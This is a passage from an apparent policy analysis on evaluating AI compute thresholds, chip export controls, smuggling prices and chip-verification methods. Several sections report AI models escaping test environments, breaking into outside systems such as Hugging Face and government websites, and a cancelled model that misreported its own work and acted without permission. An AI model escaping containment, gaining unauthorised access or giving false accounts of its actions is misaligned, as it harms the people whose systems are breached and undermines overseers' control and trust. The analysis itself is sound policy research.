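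Whether a fixed compute threshold becomes too strict or too lax depends on what counts as dangerous. If danger means a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, efficiency gains allow more dangerous models to fall below the threshold. If it means only abilities that defenders have not yet prepared for, the danger stays at the frontier, while ordinary models increasingly exceed the threshold and cause false alarms. Companies that complain about red tape and researchers who complain about gaps may therefore both be right under their own definitions of danger.

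Distillation has a similar effect, since a distilled model may score like one trained with several times as much compute.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier model below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, enlarge a trained model, or use unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* examines covers compute used at run time. The paper gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might match one trained with 10^26 by reasoning longer or trying a problem many times.

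Extending the thresholds to run-time compute would be difficult. A model with 50 billion active parameters does about 10^11 operations for each token it produces. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10^15 operations, and a thousand attempts at one question take 10^18. That is a hundred-millionth of the American thresholds, yet a hacker may need only one good answer. A regulator could measure the total compute a company uses to run its models, but that mostly reflects how many customers the company has.

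Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success, is a form of training, so its compute counts towards the thresholds, but outsiders find it hard to measure. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as above 10^25 operations but gives no figure for either. It usually estimates undisclosed compute from test scores, but reasoning models score better than their training compute would suggest. A developer can also add reinforcement learning to a finished model in stages, so a model may cross a threshold long after its first release.

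According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. R1 is a reason to doubt the second condition. The first condition could fail if developers learn to train a large model across many clusters, each too small to attract attention. The law would still count the same amount of compute, but the training run would be easier to hide. Ansari notes that no regime he examined has a technical way to detect whether a company has split a run to avoid reporting it.

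### Looking for models just below the line

If companies dislike the duties enough, some will stop training just short of the threshold. Tax economists call this bunching, since taxpayers often report incomes just below the level where a higher rate begins. To detect it, a researcher estimates how many models each band of compute would contain without the law, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the bands farther from the threshold. In this invented example, the threshold is at 1.0.

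| Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Expected models | Observed models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.4 to 2.0 | 6 | 6 |

There are four more models than expected just below the threshold and four fewer than expected just above it, so about four developers seem to have limited their training compute to stay under it. The shortfall above the threshold matters as much as the excess below it, because an excess alone would more likely mean that many companies happened to own clusters of about the same size.

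Public estimates are too rough for this test. Epoch AI's benchmark method has an average error of a factor of 2.2, which is enough to move a model two bands in the table. When Epoch AI tried the method on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing the model above the threshold. Errors of that size would spread a cluster of models at 0.9 times the threshold across the whole table.

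Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 can't show whether models bunch just below that threshold, because it leaves those models out. It is still a useful baseline because it dates from mid-2025, before the European duties began. It puts six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. If a similar list for 2027 has hardly any models in that range and many just below it, developers avoiding the threshold would be a good explanation.

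The Commission could do the test properly because the AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, to record their training compute and give the figure to the Commission on request. Companies could still understate their compute, which would make the figures bunch just below the threshold even if nobody had trained a smaller model. Checking a few suspicious cases against electricity use or chip purchases would help tell false reports from real restraint.

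Any bunching just below the threshold would probably be among smaller developers. A frontier company would have to cut its training compute by about 99 per cent to stay under the European threshold, and avoiding fines and paperwork would not justify that. So if the largest developers don't bunch, that would not show that they find the duties easy.

Developers who used the techniques in *Beyond Training* to avoid the threshold would not produce a cluster of models just below it. A developer that fine-tuned a small model and ran it for longer might use only 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, far below the threshold. To find such avoidance, an evaluator should look for models that score unusually well for their training compute, then check whether they became more common after the law. Many of these models would score well because of better algorithms rather than avoidance.

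### Did the companies change?

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Alston Privacy. All three companies already had frameworks by then, so counting frameworks would show full compliance and no change from before the law.

Comparing covered developers with uncovered ones can make a law seem to discourage frameworks when nearly all the covered developers already had one. Suppose that 9 of 10 covered developers had a framework before the law and all 10 have one afterwards, a gain of 10 percentage points. Among 10 smaller developers that the law does not cover, the number rises from 2 to 5, a gain of 30 points. Difference-in-differences then gives an effect of 10 − 30 = −20 points, even though the covered group could not have gained more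 than 10.

The contents of the frameworks are more informative. An evaluator could compare the versions from before and after SB 53 and check whether each promise names a test, a result that would trigger action, and the action. The law lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives the company a reason to keep its promises but also to make them vaguer.

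SB 53 may also have stopped companies from abandoning safeguards. Without it, a developer under pressure from a competitor might have dropped its framework in 2026. In that case the law had a large effect even though the developer's behavior did not change. The best evidence would come from developers that face the same competition but are not covered by the law. If several of them weakened their frameworks while the covered developers did not, SB 53 probably made a difference.

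The revocation of the executive order can help show whether threshold laws affect how thoroughly developers test their models. No such law applied to American developers from January 2025 until the European duties began in August. If they tested less thoroughly in those months and more thoroughly afterwards, the laws were probably responsible. If testing continued as before, companies were doing it for other reasons, although some may have been preparing for the European law.

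Incident reports are a poor measure of a law's effect because, as with seizures of smuggled chips, a rise can mean more incidents or better reporting. Bot Mutiny notes that New York's reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may not be able to count them. The definitions of a reportable incident are also narrow. In New York, they include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, so a similar escape might not qualify.

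Companies have disclosed such incidents anyway. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and Anthropic said that its model had attacked three organisations during testing. In September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said that a Gemini model had guessed credentials and entered the systems of three companies. The victims might have gone public if the developers had not, so fear of exposure could explain the disclosures as well as any law could. To judge whether the laws gave governments earlier warning, an evaluator needs to know when each regulator and the public first heard of each incident.

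Release delays allow a better comparison, because one company often releases the same model in several places. If a model reaches American users on 1 March and European users on 1 May, its training, its test results and the company's finances cannot explain the two-month gap. Some of the gap may come from European privacy or competition law, so the evaluator would still need to know the company's reasons for it. The comparison would also show no delay if the company held the model back everywhere until its European paperwork was ready.

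For most other measures, the timing of the laws makes their effects hard to isolate. The European duties, SB 53 and European enforcement all began within twelve months, and they cover mostly the same few companies. In the same period, the models became much better at hacking and several escaped from tests. If these companies test longer in 2027 than they did in 2025, a before-and-after comparison could not show whether the cause was European law, California law or the changes in the models.

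### OpenAI's cancelled release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

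The cancellation is the kind of outcome supporters of threshold laws hope for, in which a developer tests a model, finds a problem and holds it back. SB 53 and the AI Act both covered OpenAI at the time, and the European Commission had gained its enforcement powers eight weeks earlier. Someone who compared only the dates could easily count the cancellation as a success for either law.

There are several other explanations for the delay, and most have better evidence. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. OpenAI's chief executive had joined the call for a slower pace, and its president was due at the White House the next day. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", meaning OpenAI's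 own standard, and Beaumont does not mention any law. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since customers may not want an agent that misreports its own work.

The laws' contribution deserves a 2, meaning little or none, on the scale that Hufbauer and colleagues use for sanctions. Internal documents could raise the score to a 3. For example, they might show that OpenAI's lawyers warned that releasing a model with these results would break the company's published framework, and that California could fine it for doing so. A public case about a deceptive model would matter more to OpenAI than the fine, which would be trivial.

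The laws could also have contributed earlier, by making the tests that found the problem more thorough. But OpenAI was testing its models for serious dangers years before either law took effect, so this claim would also need evidence, such as a test OpenAI added in 2025 or 2026 to comply.

Whatever caused the delay, the public waited at most about two months for a model at least as capable, because OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by the start of December.

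### The Commission's planned investigations

The European case looks easier to attribute to the law. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's escapes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies. Without the AI Act there would be no such investigation.

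But an investigation does not by itself show that the law has achieved its purpose, which is to change what regulators know and what companies do. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The voluntary documents are a fair estimate of what the Commission would have learned without legal powers, and anything new in the formal replies is an effect of the law. The estimate may be a little too high, because the companies knew when they volunteered the documents that the Commission could soon demand them.

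The compute threshold probably contributed little here, because officials already knew that OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models. It would matter more for a developer that nobody was watching.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers that. If the exemption applies, the threshold selected the right models but the duties began too late, since the models did their damage before any customer could use them. To fix this, lawmakers would have to apply the duties from the start of training or internal use, because moving the threshold would not change when the duties begin.

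The order of events helps show whether the law changed the companies' conduct. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, and the Commission sent its requests in October. If OpenAI and Anthropic had already secured their test environments by September, the incidents and the publicity were enough, and the requests made little difference. If the main improvements came after October and dealt with the points the Commission had raised, such as whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, it is more likely that the law contributed.

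Google could serve as a comparison for judging whether formal investigations lead companies to improve containment. Its model also broke into other companies' systems during a test, but Bloomberg's report names only OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of formal investigations. If all three companies improve their containment equally in 2027, the investigations may have added little, or they may have frightened Google into acting too, in which case the comparison would hide their effect.

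## Which indicators are informative and how to read them

An evaluator learns more from an indicator the more its probability depends on whether the measure works. Tencent's late model and OpenAI's cancelled release fit the view that regulation is working, and Kimi K3 fits the view that it is failing, but all three are weak evidence because each could easily have happened either way.

### A test with two probabilities

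Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50 per cent probability that the chip controls work, having decided that "work" means adding at least three months to the lag of Chinese models. A Chinese developer then releases a model close to the American frontier. The evaluator thinks this had an 80 per cent chance of happening if the controls work and a 90 per cent chance if they don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives:

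(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 47%

The evaluator's confidence falls by only three percentage points. The two probabilities are illustrative, but they should be close together because the controls have probably added one to five months to a lag that already varies by several months from one model to the next.

Now take the November rule on chip rental, again starting from 50 per cent. Suppose that in 2027 delays are concentrated among the developers that had rented the most compute abroad. The evaluator puts the chance of this at 60 per cent if the rule works and 20 per cent if it doesn't, since heavy renters could also fall behind for other reasons:

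(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

The evaluator also has to lower confidence in the rule if the delays turn out not to be concentrated among heavy renters. That result has a 40 per cent chance if the rule works and an 80 per cent chance if it doesn't, so confidence falls from 50 to 33 per cent. By the same reasoning, a missing launch is more informative than a launch. If no Chinese developer came near the frontier in the period, the chances would be 20 per cent if the controls work and 10 per cent if they don't, and confidence in the controls would rise from 50 to 67 per cent.

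Writing the probabilities down shows where people disagree. Someone who expected working controls to keep Chinese developers far behind might put the chance of a near-frontier release at 40 per cent instead of the evaluator's 80, and would end at 31 per cent instead of 47. Their disagreement is about what a working control would do, since they agree about the model.

The evaluator can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they treated two reports of the same delays as separate findings, 75 per cent would become 90.

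### Seven indicators

The table is ordered by the steps through which a rule affects a danger. Each prediction is relative to a forecast of what would happen without the measure.

| Indicator | Data, and who could collect them | If the measure works | If it fails | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips obtained | Licence, customs and chip-location records; the Bureau of Industry and Security | China gets fewer advanced chips | Smuggling makes up for lost legal sales | China's own import restrictions |
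| Accessible compute | Cloud companies' records of what each customer rents; the Bureau or accredited auditors | Chinese companies can use less compute in total, at home and abroad | They rent or make what they can't import | Renters that hide their owners |
| Cost per unit of compute | Rental and resale prices; market-data firms and journalists | Prices in China rise relative to prices elsewhere | The gap between them doesn't grow | Growing demand in China |
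| Training scale | Each model's parameters, training data and compute; researchers and the European Commission | The largest Chinese runs grow more slowly, above all at companies that lost chips | They grow as fast as forecast | Developers moving compute from training to running models |
| Capability lag | Private tests of both countries' models; CAISI and Epoch AI | The lag is longer than forecast | The lag matches the forecast | Distillation |
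| Dangerous-capability lag | Tests of hacking and biology on open-weight models; CAISI and Britain's AISI | Dangerous abilities reach the public later | They arrive on schedule | Developers' choices about which models to publish |
| Developer conduct | Internal records of tests, safety staff and release decisions; regulators and auditors | Developers test longer or fix more because of a duty or a longer lead | They do what they had already planned | Incidents that would have alarmed them anyway |

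The first three rows apply only to chip controls. A compute threshold would first visibly affect training scale, if some developers kept their training runs just below it, but most of its effect should be on developers' conduct.

Prices can change within days of a rule, while a model trained on fewer chips may not appear for a year. The lower rows are closer to the harm governments care about, but more factors besides the measure affect them. For the November rule, an evaluator could reasonably look at prices early in 2027, accessible compute that summer, and capability at the end of the year.

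Reading the rows together helps show where a measure is failing. If China obtains fewer chips but its companies' accessible compute does not fall, they are probably renting compute. If accessible compute falls but the lag stays the same, better algorithms or distillation may have compensated for the loss, or the effect may be too small to detect. If the lag grows but American developers behave as before, the measure has lengthened the American lead without making the leading models safer.

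### Popular figures that say little alone

A rise in seizures is about as likely if chip controls work as if they fail, so an evaluator can learn little from it without knowing what share of smuggled chips officials catch.

Nvidia's lost revenue in China shows that the company sold fewer chips there. Revenue would have fallen even if every buyer had switched to rented, smuggled or Huawei chips, and it fell partly because Beijing kept Nvidia's chips out. Revenue is more informative alongside the price of the same chips in China. If sales fall and the price rises, buyers still want the chips and can't get enough of them. If both fall, buyers probably want fewer Nvidia chips, perhaps because Huawei's have improved.

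The number of companies added to the Entity List mainly measures how active enforcement officials are. A government may list a hundred companies because it is closing the last smuggling routes or because it has just discovered many new ones. It is more informative to track what happens afterwards, for example whether shipments through the region fall or move to newly registered companies.

The number of published safety policies is almost useless for judging the effect of the threshold laws, because the leading American developers had policies before any law required them. A better indicator is a test that a developer added after a law passed and that its staff say was a response to the law, because we would be much less likely to see this if the law had no effect.

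### What prices show

Prices are the quickest public evidence on chip controls. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report, covers late 2025 and April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* covers the summer. The later prices come from Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) and 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026). The last column assumes a US price of $500,000 in 2025 and $550,000 afterwards.

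| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Multiple of the American price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | $1 million | 1.8 |
| Mid-2026 | $1.1 million | 2.0 |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| 26 November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 6.2 |
| 3 December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 |

The multiples are rough. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives an American price of about $400,000, which would raise the mid-2026 multiple from 2.0 to 2.8. The price Downing reports is for a "rack", which may not be quite the same product.

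A multiple above five is still good evidence of scarcity. If smugglers could easily bring in more servers, they would keep doing so for the profit until the price fell.

The cause of the scarcity is less clear. The four anonymous sources in The Standard blamed strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling that came after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in March. Three Chinese developers had reported that token use of their models rose as much as six- or sevenfold within a few months. Tom's Hardware also cites a Chinese customs freeze on chips that the United States had approved for sale. It reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price since late 2025, to as much as $82,000. Many of those servers were presumably already in China, so their price suggests a general shortage of AI chips, to which Beijing's freeze and rising demand would both have contributed.

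The price had reached $2.8 million ten days before the rental rule took effect, so a comparison starting on the date it took effect would miss most of the rise. The rule may have caused some of the earlier increase, because news of the plan had come out in August. But Nvidia had also set its cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business by early November, which could have pushed up prices.

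Quoted prices also don't measure how many servers are sold. Ferreira describes B300 servers as openly for sale, but 方 reports that dealers in Shenzhen said they had run out and were offering older chips. An evaluator should record completed sales where possible, because dealers can quote prices for servers they can't deliver.

The black-market premium applies only to the chips a company buys there. Suppose a developer gets 95 per cent of its compute at 1.6 times the American cost, the earlier estimate of the controls' average cost penalty, and the other 5 per cent at 5.5 times:

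0.95 × 1.6 + 0.05 × 5.5 ≈ 1.8

The headline price would be more than five times the American price, but the developer's average cost would be less than twice the American level.

Rental prices avoid some of these problems, because more companies rent. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, cites an index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up. A B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7 per cent. In China, the rental price rose by nearly 10 per cent from mid-November, according to 方. Subtracting one change from the other gives a difference-in-differences estimate:

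10 − (−7) = 17 percentage points

This probably overstates the rule's effect on Chinese prices. The two periods don't match, and the rule may have lowered the price in the comparison market. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, says that Asian data centres with Chinese customers now have spare capacity and are trying to sell it in the United States. The 10 per cent rise is therefore the safer figure for China, although demand could explain some of it.

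Jain's account is also direct evidence about accessible compute, because chips that Americans rent are no longer available to Chinese developers. But his company is building an exchange for computing capacity and would gain from such sales, and he named no buyers or sellers. Invoices or tenancy records from a few of the data centres would be much stronger evidence.

Rental prices from different indices can't be compared directly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, about 50 per cent above Liquid Compute's figure four days earlier. Comparing a Chinese price from one index with an American price from the other could show a false premium or hide a real one.

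Rental and purchase prices can also diverge. In April, The Standard reported Chinese rents as high as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. If that was the rent for a whole server of eight chips, it came to about $4.65 per chip an hour. Liquid Compute's American index was $4.55 in November 2025 and rose steadily for most of the following year. So Chinese companies seem to have been renting at roughly the American price, or below it, when a server cost nearly twice as much to buy in China. Perhaps the owners had bought their servers before prices rose. The purchase price alone would have made compute look scarcer than it was for companies willing to rent.

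### Licence records and audits

The best public licence data come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000, all within six months according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

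The requests are useful evidence of what Chinese companies would have bought with fewer restrictions. They are close to McGuire's assumption of three million H200s in 2026, which looked high compared with estimates of Chinese budgets. But a request doesn't commit anyone to pay. Buyers who expect officials to cut their orders have a reason to ask for more than they want, and two sellers may apply to supply the same customer.

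Export approvals are a poor measure of how many chips buyers obtained. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October came to perhaps 80,000 chips, and it then stopped shipping. The names on the licences are more useful than the totals for judging whether the controls meet their official military goal. Approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

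Outsiders seldom see these records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released some because its Republican chairman chose to use his legal powers, and the committee calls the release the most detailed in the history of the export control law. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026) describes a Democratic senator's demand for enforcement records. Politicians tend to publish what supports their case, so regular publication of requests, approvals and shipments would be more useful for research than occasional disclosures.

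An audit office can see confidential records and did not design the policy it reviews. In January 2024, the *Romney Hassan Letter to GAO on Semiconductor Export Controls* asked GAO, the congressional auditor, to assess how effective the chip controls were. GAO's review that December dealt mainly with how the Commerce Department had implemented the rules and helped companies comply. In June 2025, GAO found that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had not assessed its long-term staffing needs. Both reviews help show whether the government can enforce its rules, but they can't replace an estimate of how much compute China lost.

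The *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give the State Department 360 days to publish a quantitative assessment of the controls' effects on China's military, chip industry and AI, and on American competitiveness (congress.wiki, 2026). The department would also have to consider what buyers could get from other countries. GAO would be a more independent assessor, because the Commerce Department would help write the State Department's assessment and so would be judging its own rules.

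### Checking the chips themselves

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten ways to check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for. Avellar and Grunewald think governments and companies could introduce all ten in about a year. They propose the methods for enforcement, but an evaluation could also use the results. The table lists seven of the ten.

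| Check | What it involves | Cost or burden | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with records | High, for travel and staff | High | Owners can stage fake equipment |
| Random return | An owner must quickly send in a chip chosen at random | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | High | It needs a register of owners |
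| Location by delay | A chip answers a signal from a server at a known place | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | High | It works only when the chip is running |
| Remote video | Fixed cameras show the chips to an auditor | Lower than a visit | Medium | Owners could fake the video with AI |
| Customer checks | A seller investigates the buyer's owners and directors | Staff time or screening software | Medium | Complex company structures can hide an owner |
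| Cloud audit | A provider reports how much compute each customer used | Access to billing and usage records | Medium | Customers can split work among providers |
| Document checks | An auditor follows a sample of chips through the paperwork | Low, with automated review | Low | Sellers can forge documents |

The effectiveness ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgement of how hard each check is to evade, since nobody has tested most of these methods on smugglers. There is some reason to doubt the high rating for inspections. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put serial-number stickers on dummy servers standing in for real ones already sent to China, and that one man posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors who only counted boxes would have found nothing missing, so inspectors need to check that the machines work.

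Random returns would be especially useful for research because they could measure the share of chips that have gone missing. The government would keep a register of serial numbers, pick some at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to an embassy or similar office. Suppose it requested 1,000 chips from a register of one million, and owners failed to produce 40. The estimated share missing would be 4 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points:

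1,000,000 × 4% = 40,000 chips, with a likely range of 28,000 to 52,000

By comparison, the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute is more than five times the bottom. The sample would miss chips that never entered the register. Some owners would also fail to return a chip for innocent reasons, so inspectors would have to follow up the 40 failures. The burden on owners would be small, since requesting 1,000 chips from a million would remove 0.1 per cent of them, while one American computing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its Nvidia chips in a year because of faults.

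Location by delay depends on the speed of light. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to make the journey twice, so:

greatest possible distance in km ≈ 100 × delay in milliseconds

A chip that answers a trusted server within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres. A slow answer proves little, because congestion or deliberate rerouting can add delay. Ordinary internet routes are slower than the limit, so an auditor who assumes an ordinary route could underestimate the distance to a chip on a fast private line. An attacker who took over the trusted server could fake the measurement. Nvidia is developing its own location check for Blackwell chips, and a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

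The cloud audit would detect a Chinese company legally renting chips that are where they should be, which none of the checks above would. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November rule and treated limits on cloud companies as a future possibility. They distinguish the total compute a customer has used over a period from the computing power available to it at one moment. The rule limits computing power available at one moment, so auditors would need to know how many chips each Chinese customer could use at once, as well as how many hours it paid for.

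Governments could also survey data centres. Malaysia already has a list, since Stan reports that it has told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the rule. It could ask each one how many advanced chips it has and where its tenants' parent companies are based, ideally before the licence deadline in February. Operators with something to hide would lie, but inspectors could visit a random sample and use the errors they found to correct the total. They could also check electricity bills. A site that reports 10,000 H100s in use should draw about 12.5 megawatts, so if it draws only 5, it may have sent some of the chips elsewhere.

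The Bureau has limited money for this work. The administration has requested $450 million for it in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. They want exporters and private auditors to do much of the checking, but they admit that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or owner. An auditor the exporter chooses and pays may not check carefully, so the Bureau would do better to assign auditors itself.

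### Rules for judging

An evaluation should state its goal and target date before the results come in. For the November rule, the goal might be to reduce the compute available to Chinese developers by the end of 2027. Someone more worried about Huawei's growth could choose 2037. An evaluator may use both dates but shouldn't drop one after seeing the results.

Supporters and critics should also publish their predictions as probabilities. Suppose a supporter gives an 80 per cent chance that the ratio of American to Chinese compute will be at least 8 to 1 at the end of 2027, and a critic gives 30 per cent. A standard way to score them is to square each forecast's distance from the result, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the ratio reaches 8 to 1, they score:

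supporter: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

critic: (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49

A lower score is better. A single forecast could score well by luck, so forecasters should make a dozen or more, including some about prices and individual developers. They should also specify what happens to each forecast if the government changes the rule.

An evaluation should include a measure's costs, such as lost sales, inspections and compliance work, even when the measure achieves its goal. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a compliance burden that is growing as the Commerce Department puts more effort into enforcement and less into working with industry. Other drawbacks take years to appear. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites, and that money could help Huawei improve.

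The next step is to compare the measure with the government's other options. If a control costs $6 billion a year and adds three months to the lag, each month costs $2 billion. If better security against model theft would cost $1 billion and add two months, each month would cost $500 million. That would be a reason to improve security first, though not necessarily to drop the control, since a government can do both.

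Evaluators should say who pays them and what they have argued before. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a review of the controls that would measure how far foreign products had replaced American ones and consider whether other policies would work better. Both are fair questions, but replacement is a cost to the association's own members, and it could be high even if the controls reduce China's compute. Grunewald also has a position, since his paper with Avellar calls the controls "indispensable", and he co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate on which later ones relied.

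People with a stake in the outcome often know the most, so excluding them would make evaluations worse. It would be better for a supporter and a critic to agree on the data and the calculation before either sees the results. For the November rule, they could start with the rental records of the main Chinese developers from July 2026, before companies began preparing for it.
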